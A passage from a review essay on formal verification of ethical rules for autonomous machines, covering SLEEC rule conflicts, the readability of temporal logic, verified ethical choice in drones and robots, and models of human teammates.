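| Situational conflict | triggering the rule leads to a violation in some situations | R2 and R3, if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall |
| Redundancy | the other rules already ensure what the rule requires | a new rule requires a call within five minutes of a smoke alarm |
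| Over-restriction | the robot cannot do something desirable without breaking a rule | R3, if the user is unconscious |
| Insufficiency | the robot can obey every rule and still do something undesirable | R3′, if the robot calls two minutes after a refusal |

To check whether the rules are too restrictive, people list what the system must be able to do, and the program looks for a run in which the system does it while obeying every rule. If no such run exists, the program produces a proof, which the tool translates back into the rule language so people can see which rules prevent it. To check whether the rules are insufficient, people list their concerns, and the program looks for a run that obeys every rule but in which one of those concerns still comes true.

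If someone lists the concern that the robot calls an ambulance after a responsive user has refused, the program would find a run in which the user falls and says no, and the robot calls two minutes later. R3′ would then fail the check. But if nobody lists the concern, the program doesn't check for it, and the repaired rules pass. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say when a set of rules is sufficient, and cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. They call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules.

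Other researchers apply the same language and checks to machines that adapt. One rule in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) requires a machine that has changed its own behaviour to explain the change within two minutes.

### Help from language models

FDR reports faults as sequences of events and tocks, which an engineer can follow but a carer may not. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to help people understand and repair these faults.

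This is a fairly safe use of a language model, because people can rerun the checker after each repair. If a repair doesn't remove the conflict, FDR will find the conflict again. But FDR won't catch a repair that removes a conflict for the wrong reason. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict between R2 and R3, and FDR would accept that change even if nobody had noticed its effect on the user's refusal.

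Language models could also help earlier, when people write the rules. The checkers treat event names as labels. If a nurse writes a rule about "CallAmbulance" and a lawyer writes one about "CallEmergencySupport", the software treats the two events as unrelated unless someone specifies that one may be a case of the other. A language model could suggest such connections, and the people who wrote the rules could confirm or reject them.

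*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) combines language models with the formal analysis of SLEEC rules. People can write the same rule in several equivalent ways, with exceptions nested inside exceptions, so the paper also uses a normalised form that removes these exceptions, called defeaters, and expresses their meaning in ordinary logic. Software can compare the normalised rules more easily, but the group then has to trust that each rule still means what they wrote.

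### Two meanings of "unless"

That trust depends on what "unless" means. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) argue that a rule to open the curtains unless the user is undressed does not by itself require the robot to keep them closed when she is. Their example is that Ana attends a meeting unless she is in Rome. One can add without contradiction that she may still attend remotely from Rome, so the original sentence leaves open what happens when she is there. They therefore read "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, or "if not ψ, then φ". Adding "in which case χ" specifies what happens when ψ is true, ψ → χ.

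For the complete curtain rule, let a mean that the user asks the robot to open the curtains, d that she is dressed and h that she is highly distressed. Let o be the duty to open them, n the duty not to open them, and s the duty to explain. The rule becomes:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

In this translation, the exception for distress applies only if the exception for undress also applies. Calinescu and colleagues instead interpret their rules so that an exception can apply even if the ones before it do not, and if several apply, the outermost one determines the response.

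The two interpretations agree on the curtain rule, because the robot opens the curtains for a dressed user either way. But suppose the group changes the rule's ending so that the robot calls the nurse if the user is highly distressed, and a fully dressed, highly distressed user asks it to open the curtains. Under Troquard and colleagues' translation, the robot opens them and has no duty to call the nurse. Under Calinescu and colleagues' interpretation, it must call the nurse and has no duty to open them. In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention the other way of grouping the exceptions. Both are reasonable readings of the English sentence, and a group that agreed on it may not have noticed the ambiguity.

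*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects to treating a chain of "unless" clauses as a chain of "or"s. When only q is true, p ∨ q ∨ r is true but (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r) is false, so the meaning depends on how one splits up the chain. The paper also restates the rules with "in which case" after each exception.

Translating the rules into ordinary logic lets standard software work out the robot's duties in a given situation. Troquard and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every set of rules, though this hardly matters for a handful of rules. Their formulas also have no deadlines, which is a more practical limitation because they cannot show that R2 and R3 clash only when the alarm soon follows the fall. The formulas use separate symbols, o and n, for the duty to open the curtains and the duty not to open them. Unless an engineer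 adds that the two exclude each other, a set of rules that requires both counts as consistent.

### Can people read the rules?

Even specialists can change a rule when they restate it. Calinescu and colleagues write that the robot would enforce R3′ by blocking the emergency call unless the user assents or something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, applies. R3′ contains no exception for smoke alarms. Their description also omits the condition that the user is responsive, which the rule was repaired to include. A robot built to this description would again fail to call for an unconscious user.

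*Tool for Supporting Debugging* cites earlier evidence that lawyers, ethicists and regulators find the SLEEC language accessible. Such claims are common in research on formal specifications, but few researchers have tested them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched for temporal logic papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed to make specifications interpretable. They found 25. Three cited social science research that supported their approach, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

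Researchers do have evidence about how well people understand temporal logic, the language of the camera property. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a robot planning talk in which the speaker made a mistake introducing temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They first had 90 students in an applied logic course write and answer questions, then used the most revealing questions to test three more groups. Participants translated between English and formulas in both directions, and judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula.

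| Group | Wrong translations, formula to English | Wrong translations, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 (class of 57) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was therefore harder than reading them, and turning a requirement into a property involves writing them. The most common mistake was leaving out "always". For the camera, this would turn G (recording → consent) into recording → consent, which applies only to the first moment. If the camera is off when the robot starts, the property holds even if the camera later records without consent.

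Many participants also misunderstood "until". In standard temporal logic, "p until q", written p U q, requires q to happen eventually. Half the students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 missed this at least once when they translated formulas into English. The earlier consent property, ¬recording W yes, uses the weak version of "until", which drops this requirement. Under the standard version, ¬recording U yes, a run in which the resident never agrees would violate the property even if the camera stayed off.

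These error rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes in everyday work, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble. The students also answered without the software that would normally show them what a formula allows. But 22 of the 29 researchers worked at least partly in formal methods, and they still got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong.

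Siu and colleagues tested a task closer to validation. They asked 62 people to judge whether a specification would ensure that the blue team won a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue players had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities and time limits. Each participant judged 30 cases and could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans in which blue lost.

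The participants saw the specifications in three formats: formulas, indented English text, and decision trees. On average, they judged 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28).

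Participants usually recognised valid specifications but, worryingly, when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the specification permits. Someone who reads R3′ this way would picture the user refusing and the robot holding back, and might not ask what the robot is allowed to do a minute later.

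Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 familiar with formal methods were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A group reviewing its own rules therefore cannot rely on feeling sure, and adding an expert may not solve the problem.

The experiment is a limited guide to care robots. The participants were new to the game, lost no money for wrong answers, and had no experience of how often such specifications fail. A nurse knows much more about falls than they knew about capture the flag. SLEEC rules are also closer to ordinary English than the formulas in the study. But translating the formulas into English did not significantly help, and the gaps in R1 and R3 are easy to miss even in plain words.

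Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, a follow-up with a similar game, tested whether a method from teaching would help people judge specifications. Before judging a specification, some participants had to produce example routes that it allowed. Others did the same and also received feedback on whether their routes satisfied the specification. Neither group did significantly better than participants who had no such exercise. Overall accuracy was 65%, higher than in the earlier study, but the game was different, so the increase is not evidence that the exercise worked.

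Siu and colleagues propose other remedies, such as asking people which of several specifications is valid, showing examples next to the rules, and training people to look for ways rules can fail. For SLEEC rules, the checkers could supply the examples. Participants in Hurley and colleagues' study had to think of routes themselves, whereas LEGOS can search for a run that obeys the rules and realises a listed concern. A facilitator could then ask the user whether she would mind if the robot called an ambulance two minutes after she had told it not to. She could answer without reading R3′, although someone would still have to think of the concern first.

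## What has been proved about a machine's ethical choices?

Once a group has agreed on rules for a machine, someone still has to show that the machine follows them. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) sort the properties from their own verification work into two kinds. Implementation properties concern whether the machine applies its ethical theory correctly, which often means it always picks the least unethical action according to that theory. Scenario properties concern whether the theory gives the right answer in situations where people already know what that is, such as a fire in a house with people inside.

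Dennis and Fisher compare the two kinds to verification and validation. A machine can easily pass one check and fail the other. For example, a care robot that followed the original rule R3 exactly would pass verification, but it would fail validation because it would leave an unconscious person on the floor.

### Choosing the least bad plan

The best-known implementation proofs concern uncrewed aircraft. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) gave an aircraft's software an ethical policy, a finite set of principles ranked, with ties allowed, by how bad it is to violate each one. In one of their policies, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

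*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier prototype that shows how the software uses such a ranking. In its example, an aircraft runs low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. A planner offers three sites and lists the principles that landing at each might violate. In the ranking, higher numbers are worse.

| Landing site | Principles at risk, with rank |
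|---|---|
| Field with power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The software first compares the worst violation of each plan, which rules out the field with people. The other two plans tie at rank 4, so the software moves down the ranks until they differ. The plan involving the power lines also has a violation of rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

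The aircraft reasons this way only in emergencies. Dennis and colleagues assume that its ordinary plans, which follow the Rules of the Air, are ethical. The aircraft asks the planner for alternatives when no ordinary plan applies or the one it tried has failed.

The researchers checked the software with MCAPL, a framework for programs that make decisions based on beliefs, goals and intentions. Its model checker, AJPF, runs such a program with every combination of external inputs it could receive. The properties AJPF checks can include the operator B, "the agent believes", as well as the usual temporal operators. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF can check the code the machine will run, so nobody has to translate the program into a separate model by hand. The paper gives the example property that the agent will eventually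 believe it has reached its goal. An agent with a faulty position sensor could satisfy this property while in the wrong place.

In 2013, Dennis and colleagues checked a case in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then suggests a left turn (which breaks the right-turn rule), an emergency landing (which breaks a rule about flying below 500 feet and risks hitting objects on the ground as well as aircraft) or a return to base (which risks hitting an aircraft). The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so the plans could fail in any order. It confirmed four properties, one for each principle. In essence, if the chosen plan violates a principle, every other untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

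These four properties are slightly weaker than the claim that the aircraft always picks the most ethical plan. After the left turn failed, the software chose to return to base. All four properties would still have held if it had chosen the emergency landing, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft, the worst violation on the list. Dennis and colleagues note that similar further properties can establish the full claim.

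A larger limitation is that the proof covers only what happens after the plans are labelled. The 2016 paper claims only that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In the 2013 prototype, the labels came from planners hard-coded for each scenario. If a planner overlooks the people in a field or never suggests the best site, the aircraft may land on people without violating the property. The labels, like Drechsler and Plump's, also ignore severity, so a field with one person in it counts the same as a field with a hundred.

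Labelling is probably harder for a care robot than for an aircraft. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed machines that reason about ethics and found that the case studies either used very simple methods to gather evidence about a situation or were given the evidence. A simulation can predict a collision, but they doubt that it can establish a risk to someone's autonomy or predict how private information will spread through a family.

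The proof also assumes that the ranking is correct. In another scenario from 2013, an uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue straight into a crewed aircraft. In the text, hitting the crewed aircraft is ranked as worst (4) and damaging the uncrewed aircraft as least bad (1), but the program printed in the paper swaps these numbers. Under the paper's definition, the aircraft would then continue straight on. This is probably a slip in the printed version, since Dennis and colleagues report that the aircraft turned left. But if an engineer made the same slip in a real policy and derived the properties from it, the checker would still confirm that the aircraft always picks the least bad plan.

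### A robot that steps in front of a person

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, applied the method to a physical robot. They describe its controller as the first of its kind to have its ethical reasoning formally verified. For the test, they used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics: a robot must not injure a person or allow harm through inaction, must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. The laws are familiar and have a clear order, though the researchers did not consider them a viable code of ethics.

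The experiments used two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot played a person and walked towards one of two objects. The other robot simulated its options and scored each by how close the "person" would come to danger, how far the robot itself would end up from where it had been told to go, and how close it would come to danger. In one trial, the "person" ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object and then headed there too. The robot first blocked the way, then obeyed the order once the "person" had stopped.

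To prove properties of the robot's choices, Bremner and colleagues automatically translated the decision-making part of its Python program into a form that AJPF could check. They replaced the arena and the simulator with every possible ranking of the options, supplied by the checker. Under each law, option 1 can be better than option 2, worse, or equally good, so the three laws alone give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The properties checked follow the priority of the laws. For example, if the robot picks an option that obeys its order less well than another, the option it picked must be safer for the person. With two options, the model had 1,192 states, and each of the three checks took less than a minute.

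Three options make three pairs to compare, which gives 27³ = 19,683 combinations for the laws alone. The researchers stopped that check after a week. They also tried to prove that the robot always picks an option, but the checker quickly returned a counterexample with inconsistent rankings, in which option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3, and option 3 beats option 1. No option is best in that case, so the robot does nothing. The researchers then assumed consistent rankings, which reduced the model to 1,708,076 states, and all the properties held. The checks for the three laws took between 64 and 76 hours each. Bremner and colleagues argue informally that distances in physical space produce consistent rankings, so the assumption is reasonable here.

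They also argue that checking three options is sufficient because the robot generates three additional options when it sees someone heading for danger. But the robot adds these to the options it already has, so in the rescue trial it compared five: the two objects and three points at which it could intercept the "person". The result probably extends to five options because the program compares them in pairs, but the model checker did not establish this.

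The printed formulas are also hard for an outsider to check. The paper first explains its comparison symbol as "preferable" but then defines it to mean "worse". The formula for the first law therefore requires either what the researchers intended or the opposite, depending on which meaning the reader uses.

Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the proof did not check whether the robot's preferences match those of the people affected. One preference is easy to dispute because the robot assumes that the person doesn't know which objects are dangerous. It would step in front of a firefighter on her way to a fire, and every proved property would still hold. Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey has a better model for such cases, in which a home robot could make sure that a smoker knows the risks and then let him smoke. The robot's behaviour also depends on thresholds for how much danger counts. If the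 engineers set the threshold for the robot's own danger high, it becomes more inclined to protect itself.

An earlier attempt to verify a related robot shows the risk of leaving out the physical world. According to Bremner and colleagues, that model placed the robot on a five-by-five grid and produced probabilities very different from those measured in experiments. Their own proof avoids this problem by covering every ranking, however the world behaves, but for that reason it cannot be used to calculate how often the robot reaches the person in time.

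### The house that would not evacuate

Scenario properties require people to decide in advance what the machine should do. For the aircraft, Dennis and Fisher use a version of the emergency landing that includes an empty field among the possible sites. They checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. This result is modest, but the check would catch a reversed ranking of the sites.

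The second example is a smart home that has to respond to a fire at night. The house can turn on the lights, try to evacuate people, do both or do neither. People leave only if the house tries to evacuate them and they can see. The engineers gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. Turning on the lights and trying to evacuate people gives a total of 9, so a house that chose by simply adding the values would do both.

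But this house used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad effects. An action must pass five tests to be allowed. The table shows how the tests apply to turning on the lights and to evacuating, using the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher give.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The action itself is not bad | passes: neither action has a negative value |
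| No intended effect is bad | fails: the house intends the lights to be on, which has a value of −1 |
| Some intended effect is good | unclear: the house intends people to leave, but the model lists no value for this |
| No bad effect is the means to a good one | fails: the lights let people see, so they can leave and be safe |
| The total is positive | passes: 10 − 1 = 9 |

Dennis and Fisher discuss only the failure of the fourth test, although the second fails too. Both tests fail whatever the size of the numbers. If safety had a value of a million and turning on the lights had a penalty of a thousandth, the house would still not turn them on. Evacuating in the dark doesn't work either, because nobody can see to leave.

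The researchers tried to verify that the house would always evacuate in a fire, by day or night. The result surprised them, and they admit that they had not fully understood the conditions of double-effect reasoning. The program applied those conditions correctly, so it would have passed a check of the implementation alone.

Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue against relying on stakeholder sign-off. When a machine's values are written out, residents and experts can read and approve them, and one could argue that the machine is then "correct by construction" and needs no further verification. In this case, a resident would have had to approve three statements: electricity costs something, safety is worth much more, and one should not do something bad as a means to something good. Each sounds sensible, and many people would probably approve them without working out what they imply together,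 which is necessary to see the problem.

This is one anecdote about developers, not an experiment with residents. But Siu and colleagues' participants had similar trouble with a simpler task, so I see little reason to expect residents to do better. Asking residents to approve outcomes as well as values would help. They could understand "If there is a fire at night, the house will leave the lights off and nobody will get out" without special training.

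The researchers who first described the system could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of having the lights on. The bad effect would then be a by-product of the light rather than the means by which people escape. This changes the result of the fourth test, even though the house, the fire and everyone's values stay the same. The machine's ethical judgement therefore depends on how an engineer divides an event into causes and effects, which most residents would not think to ask about.

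Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an industry proposal for how self-driving cars should behave, into a deontic logic. In this logic, a car ought to do something if all of its best available choices guarantee it. They found that some of the proposal's logical consequences were undesirable. They also developed a model-checking algorithm for the logic and used it to check obligations of a car controller from earlier research. Their results concern the car's obligations in a model that assigns values to outcomes, so they depend on those values, just as the house's decision depends on its own.

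A scenario check, like the list of concerns for SLEEC rules, covers only what someone has thought of. If a dilemma has no agreed answer, there is also nothing to compare the machine's choice with.

### The right decision, too late

A machine can also make the right choice but carry it out too slowly. A proof that covers only its decision-making would not reveal this, because the delay comes from the rest of the design.

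Calinescu and colleagues describe how to check the whole design of the care robot ALMI. Engineers draw the robot's behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning. Software translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the timed language the toolkit also uses for SLEEC rules, and a model checker or theorem prover determines whether the design conforms to the rules. The usual definitions of conformance do not work here because they cannot separate the robot's actions from the information it needs. For example, a rule may depend on whether the user assents without specifying how the robot finds out. The toolkit therefore uses its own definition, which treats such information separately.

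In their illustrative example, the engineers have accidentally given finishing the current task priority over emergencies. Rule R3 requires the robot to call for help within four minutes of a fall if the user assents. The checker returns this counterexample:

| Minutes after the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal |
| 3 | The robot stops fetching ingredients |
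| 5 | The robot registers that the user assents, and calls for help |

In the counterexample, the robot does what the user wants, but a minute late. Engineers can use this to estimate how much to change. The robot needs two minutes between abandoning its task and making the call, so if that stays the same, it can spend at most two minutes on the ingredients after a fall and still meet the deadline. The engineers could also have the robot ask for assent immediately, while it is still putting down the pasta.

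Once a design passes, existing tools can translate the diagram into code for a simulation or a real robot. Calinescu and colleagues expect the guarantee to carry over to the running machine. This requires the translation to be correct and the robot to act as quickly as it does in the model. For example, a robot that needs three attempts to understand a person lying face down may still call for help too late.

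### A patient who refuses her medicine

All of these methods treat a statement as either true or false, which is awkward for conditions such as "seriously ill". Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Their care robot decides what to do when a competent adult refuses her medicine. It rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition, and uses these ratings to estimate the risk of physical harm. It accepts her refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if the risk is medium, and tries again immediately if the risk is high.

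Dyoub and Lisi split these instructions into 12 simple rules and represented them as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from the conditions of a rule to its conclusion. They then checked every path through the diagram for four kinds of structural error: missing links, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules. They found none. But the check covers only the shape of the rules, so the diagram would still pass if someone swapped "accept" and "try again immediately".

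Dyoub and Lisi also compared the robot's rules with a reference version developed with medical experts. The robot's rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine and one of the experts' rules. After adding both, the researchers tested two numerical cases. In one, the patient was severely ill (true to degree 0.9) and in a bad mental condition (0.8), and the experts expected "high risk" to be true to a degree above 0.7. The calculation takes the lower of the two values and multiplies it by the rule's certainty, 0.9, which gives 0.72.

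The other case failed. For a moderately ill patient in a good mental condition, with medium long-term consequences, the experts expected "try again later" to score above 0.7, but it scored 0.64. The calculation also seems to omit a step in the paper's own formula, multiplying the result by the last rule's certainty of 0.8, which would give about 0.51. Given the rules' certainties, the score could not exceed 0.64 even if every fact about the patient were certain. Better sensors therefore could not raise it above 0.7, and the experts would have to change either the rules' certainties or the result they expect.

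When they published, Dyoub and Lisi had programmed the part that estimates risk but were still working on the full system. They describe their example as a conflict between the patient's autonomy and her health, but the robot estimates only physical harm, which leaves out much of what makes the situation an ethical dilemma. If the risk is high and she refuses again, nothing in the published rules stops the robot from asking her indefinitely. The check for circular reasoning does not detect this loop because it is in the conversation, not in the rules.

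## How can a proof include the human teammate?

A checker can find the loop in the medicine robot's conversation only if the model also includes the patient. Describing what she might do is harder than describing the robot, because there is no source code to work from. Engineers have modeled people as free to do anything at any time, as following a procedure, as making typical errors in that procedure, or as taking actions with certain probabilities. The choice of model affects what a proof can establish.

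### One property, four nurses

Suppose the nurse must answer an alert within four minutes of a fall, written G (fall → F[0,4] answered). All numbers in this example are invented. The robot alerts the nurse within one minute of the fall. Her procedure is to notice the alert (up to 30 seconds), finish what she is doing (up to one minute) and open the call (up to 30 seconds).

| Human model | What the nurse may do | Result |
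|---|---|---|
| Any action at any time | anything, including nothing | fails: she never answers |
| Task procedure | follow the procedure | holds: she answers by minute 3 |
| Procedure with typical errors | silence the alert once and forget it; the robot repeats it after 2 minutes | fails: she may answer as late as minute 5.5 |
| The same errors, redesigned robot | silence the alert once; the robot repeats it after 30 seconds | holds: she answers by minute 4 |
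| Probabilistic model, redesigned robot | answer an alert (92%), silence it (6%) or be away from her desk (2%) | holds with a probability of 97.5% |

The camera example used the most permissive model, since the resident could say yes or no at any moment. A property that holds under this model holds for every nurse, however tired or careless. But a property that requires the nurse to act will usually fail, because the model allows her to do nothing. The model is still useful for checking guarantees that depend only on the robot, such as sending the alert within a minute.

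With the procedure, the property holds with a minute to spare, which the engineer could use to let the robot first ask the resident if she is hurt. But the result applies only to a nurse who never forgets anything. When the engineer adds errors, the checker finds a run in which the nurse silences the alert at minute 1.5, the robot repeats it at minute 3.5, and the nurse answers at minute 5.5. Repeating the alert sooner fixes this for one slip, but two slips could still take five minutes, so the guarantee has to include the number of slips it allows. The guarantee also covers only the errors somebody listed, and the list might not include opening the call from the wrong flat.

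The probability in the last row is 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.92, so about one fall in 40 goes unanswered for too long. This calculation treats the nurse as equally likely to answer the first alert and the repeat. If she silences the first alert because she is busy, and answers only half of the repeats, the probability drops to 95% and the number of failures doubles.

### An astronaut who follows the plan

In *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*, Webster, Dennis and colleagues took a task procedure for an astronaut working outside a base on the moon or Mars and wrote it in Brahms, a NASA language for describing how people and machines work together. Each agent has beliefs and rules for what to do based on them.

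Their astronaut can build structures, collect rocks, have the rover film her, return to the base, or send the rover off to work alone. If she is outside and it is early enough in the day, she considers building something and has a 25% chance of deciding to do it. She then tells the rover, walks to the site and builds for 60 minutes. The rover helps her, but drops its task if she changes her mind.

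The 25% probability matters only when the researchers simulate a working day. For the proof, they automatically translated the model for the SPIN model checker. SPIN explores runs in which she decides to build and runs in which she doesn't, so any probability other than 0% or 100% would give the same result. The translation also lets SPIN check properties about an agent's beliefs, as AJPF does.

The modelled astronaut is free to choose what she does, but she always does it properly and announces her plan, and the rover always detects a change. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that a real astronaut might not tell the rover, and suggest that a monitoring system could infer her activity and send the message for her. They model both cases as the same message. But a monitoring system can guess wrong, and a proof about this model would not cover a case where the astronaut is lying injured next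 to a half-built wall and the rover brings her tools because the system inferred that she was building.

### Starting from what can go wrong

The requirements for the dressing robot came from a hazard analysis, in which specialists go through a task and ask what could go wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that some hazards were human errors in a particular step, such as the user blocking the robot's path, and some were human errors that could happen at any point. The rest were robot faults, which the analysts found by asking what would happen if the robot left out an action, did it when it shouldn't, did it too early or too late, or used a wrong value.

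The 146 plain-language requirements became 117 distinct formal ones, partly because different hazards can call for the same response. For example, two entries about a user getting in the way led to one formula, which requires the robot to pause and remind the user when it detects a possible collision. The work took ten weeks and included about ten hours of discussion with an expert on robot-assisted dressing.

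These requirements include human error without predicting how often it happens. The error, or a sign of it, goes on the left side of the formula, and the robot's duty goes on the right. For example, if the robot loses track of the user, it stops moving. This is sensible when the user's arm is in a sleeve, because she may move unexpectedly for many reasons. However, the left side often depends on the robot's own perception. If the robot loses track of her without noticing, the formula doesn't require it to stop. A separate requirement says the robot must detect possible collisions with a probability of at least 0.9, so a robot that misses one in ten can still comply.

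Chakraborty and colleagues also found a conflict between two rules for unclear commands. The robot must confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately, but if the user's speech is incomplete, it must first use more than one channel of communication. Both rules apply when a user mumbles a risky command. The researchers propose replacing the duty to confirm with a rule that the robot must use several channels before it confirms, though they do not report whether this removed all the conflicts. A robot that never asks the user what she meant would satisfy the new rule, because it no longer requires the robot to confirm anything.

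The study covers only requirements, and the researchers did not verify a robot against them.

### A handover that worked 88 times in 100

Researchers in Liverpool and Bristol combined a probabilistic model with simulation and experiments in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. Their robot hands a table leg to a person and should let go only if she looks at the leg, has her hand on it and pulls gently. The researchers aimed to compare the success rates from the three methods and investigate any disagreement.

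In the first formal model, the handover succeeded with 99.9995% probability. The model assumed a perfect human partner. It included a parameter for the chance that she gets bored or distracted, but the researchers set it to zero because they were interested in the robot's reliability with a willing, experienced partner. The robot could also keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds before timing out, so an occasional wrong reading had little effect.

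The simulation gave a success rate of 80%, mainly because the robot kept dropping the table leg, a failure the formal model had left out. A test of the real robot's grip showed that it dropped the object only three times in 100, so the simulated hand dropped things too often. Ten volunteers then practised with the robot and did ten handovers each. Of these 100 attempts, 88 succeeded, two failed because of the grip, seven because the robot did not register the person's pull, and three because it misjudged where the person's hand was.

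The researchers used these failure rates to adjust the other two methods. The simulation then gave 87.8%. In the formal model, they allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, added grip failures, and added a software crash that had occurred once in 500 simulated runs. The result was 88.0%.

This agreement is weak evidence for the model. The formal result is the product of four success rates: 0.98 for the grip, 0.929 for pressure, 0.969 for location and 0.998 for the software. The first three come from the experiment, so the two results were almost bound to agree. The paper averages the three methods' results to 87.9% ± 0.1%, but the ± 0.1% measures only how close those results are to each other. With 88 successes in 100 attempts, the real rate could plausibly be between about 80% and 93%. Even with that range, we can conclude that the robot missed the researchers' 95% target for a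 factory and met their 60% target for a laboratory.

The disagreements were more useful because they revealed the dropped objects and the crash. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experience with a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm's requirements looked satisfactory in simulation but ran into the limits of the hardware.

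The researchers never made the modelled human less perfect, even though real people behaved differently. They attributed all seven pressure failures to volunteers pulling more gently than usual, but counted them as sensor faults. One volunteer, a robotics researcher, had four of the twelve failures, while four volunteers had none. Eight of the ten volunteers had experience with robotics. A frail resident who always pulls gently could have a much lower success rate than 88%, and the model could not predict this.

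Another requirement was that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready. The model checker gave this a probability of 1. But in the model, the person always looked, reached and pulled correctly, and the sensors never wrongly reported that she was ready. The experiments couldn't test the requirement because the volunteers were ready all 100 times. The simulation reported 53 successful tests, but it defined "ready" by the sensor readings. There were also exactly 53 simulated runs in which a sensor failed to register a person who was ready. So it seems none of the three methods included someone who looked away at the wrong moment.

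### A promise with a condition

Engineers can also leave out how the person works and write down only what the rest of the team needs from her. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each member of the team has a contract, which consists of what the member relies on (the assumption) and what the member delivers if the assumption is true (the guarantee). For the fall, the contracts could be:

- The robot guarantees G (fall → F[0,1] alert).
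- The nurse guarantees G (alert → F[0,2] answered).

Together the contracts imply G (fall → F[0,3] answered), which is stronger than the four-minute property. The engineer can check the robot separately against its own contract, which keeps the models small. If the nurse doesn't keep her contract, the robot must still send the alert, but the proof no longer guarantees that anyone answers.

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a software copilot for an air taxi. The copilot's duties come from crew resource management, the training that teaches airline pilots to work together. The copilot waits for the pilot to acknowledge its messages, and the pilot listens to its advice but makes the final decision.

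The researchers analysed two emergencies. In one, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The copilot notices that the GPS position differs from the positions from two other sensors and recommends switching away from GPS, and the pilot agrees or disagrees. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot aborts the landing, the copilot suggests alternatives, and the pilot chooses one.

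Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because one cannot really impose requirements on a person. The main one is that she responds to every sensor warning, which the formal version defines as responding exactly one time step later. They proved nine properties of the team. One is that the copilot never changes the sensor in use if the pilot disagrees. Another is that the pilot responds to warnings, which only repeats her own contract.

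Under a third property, an unreliable sensor can still be in use only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor had just become unreliable, or there was no reliable alternative. This property would fail without the pilot's contract, because she could then say nothing. The copilot would keep the old sensor because she hadn't agreed to change it, and none of the three reasons would apply. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing responses for future work. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project later analysed faults such as a delayed response.

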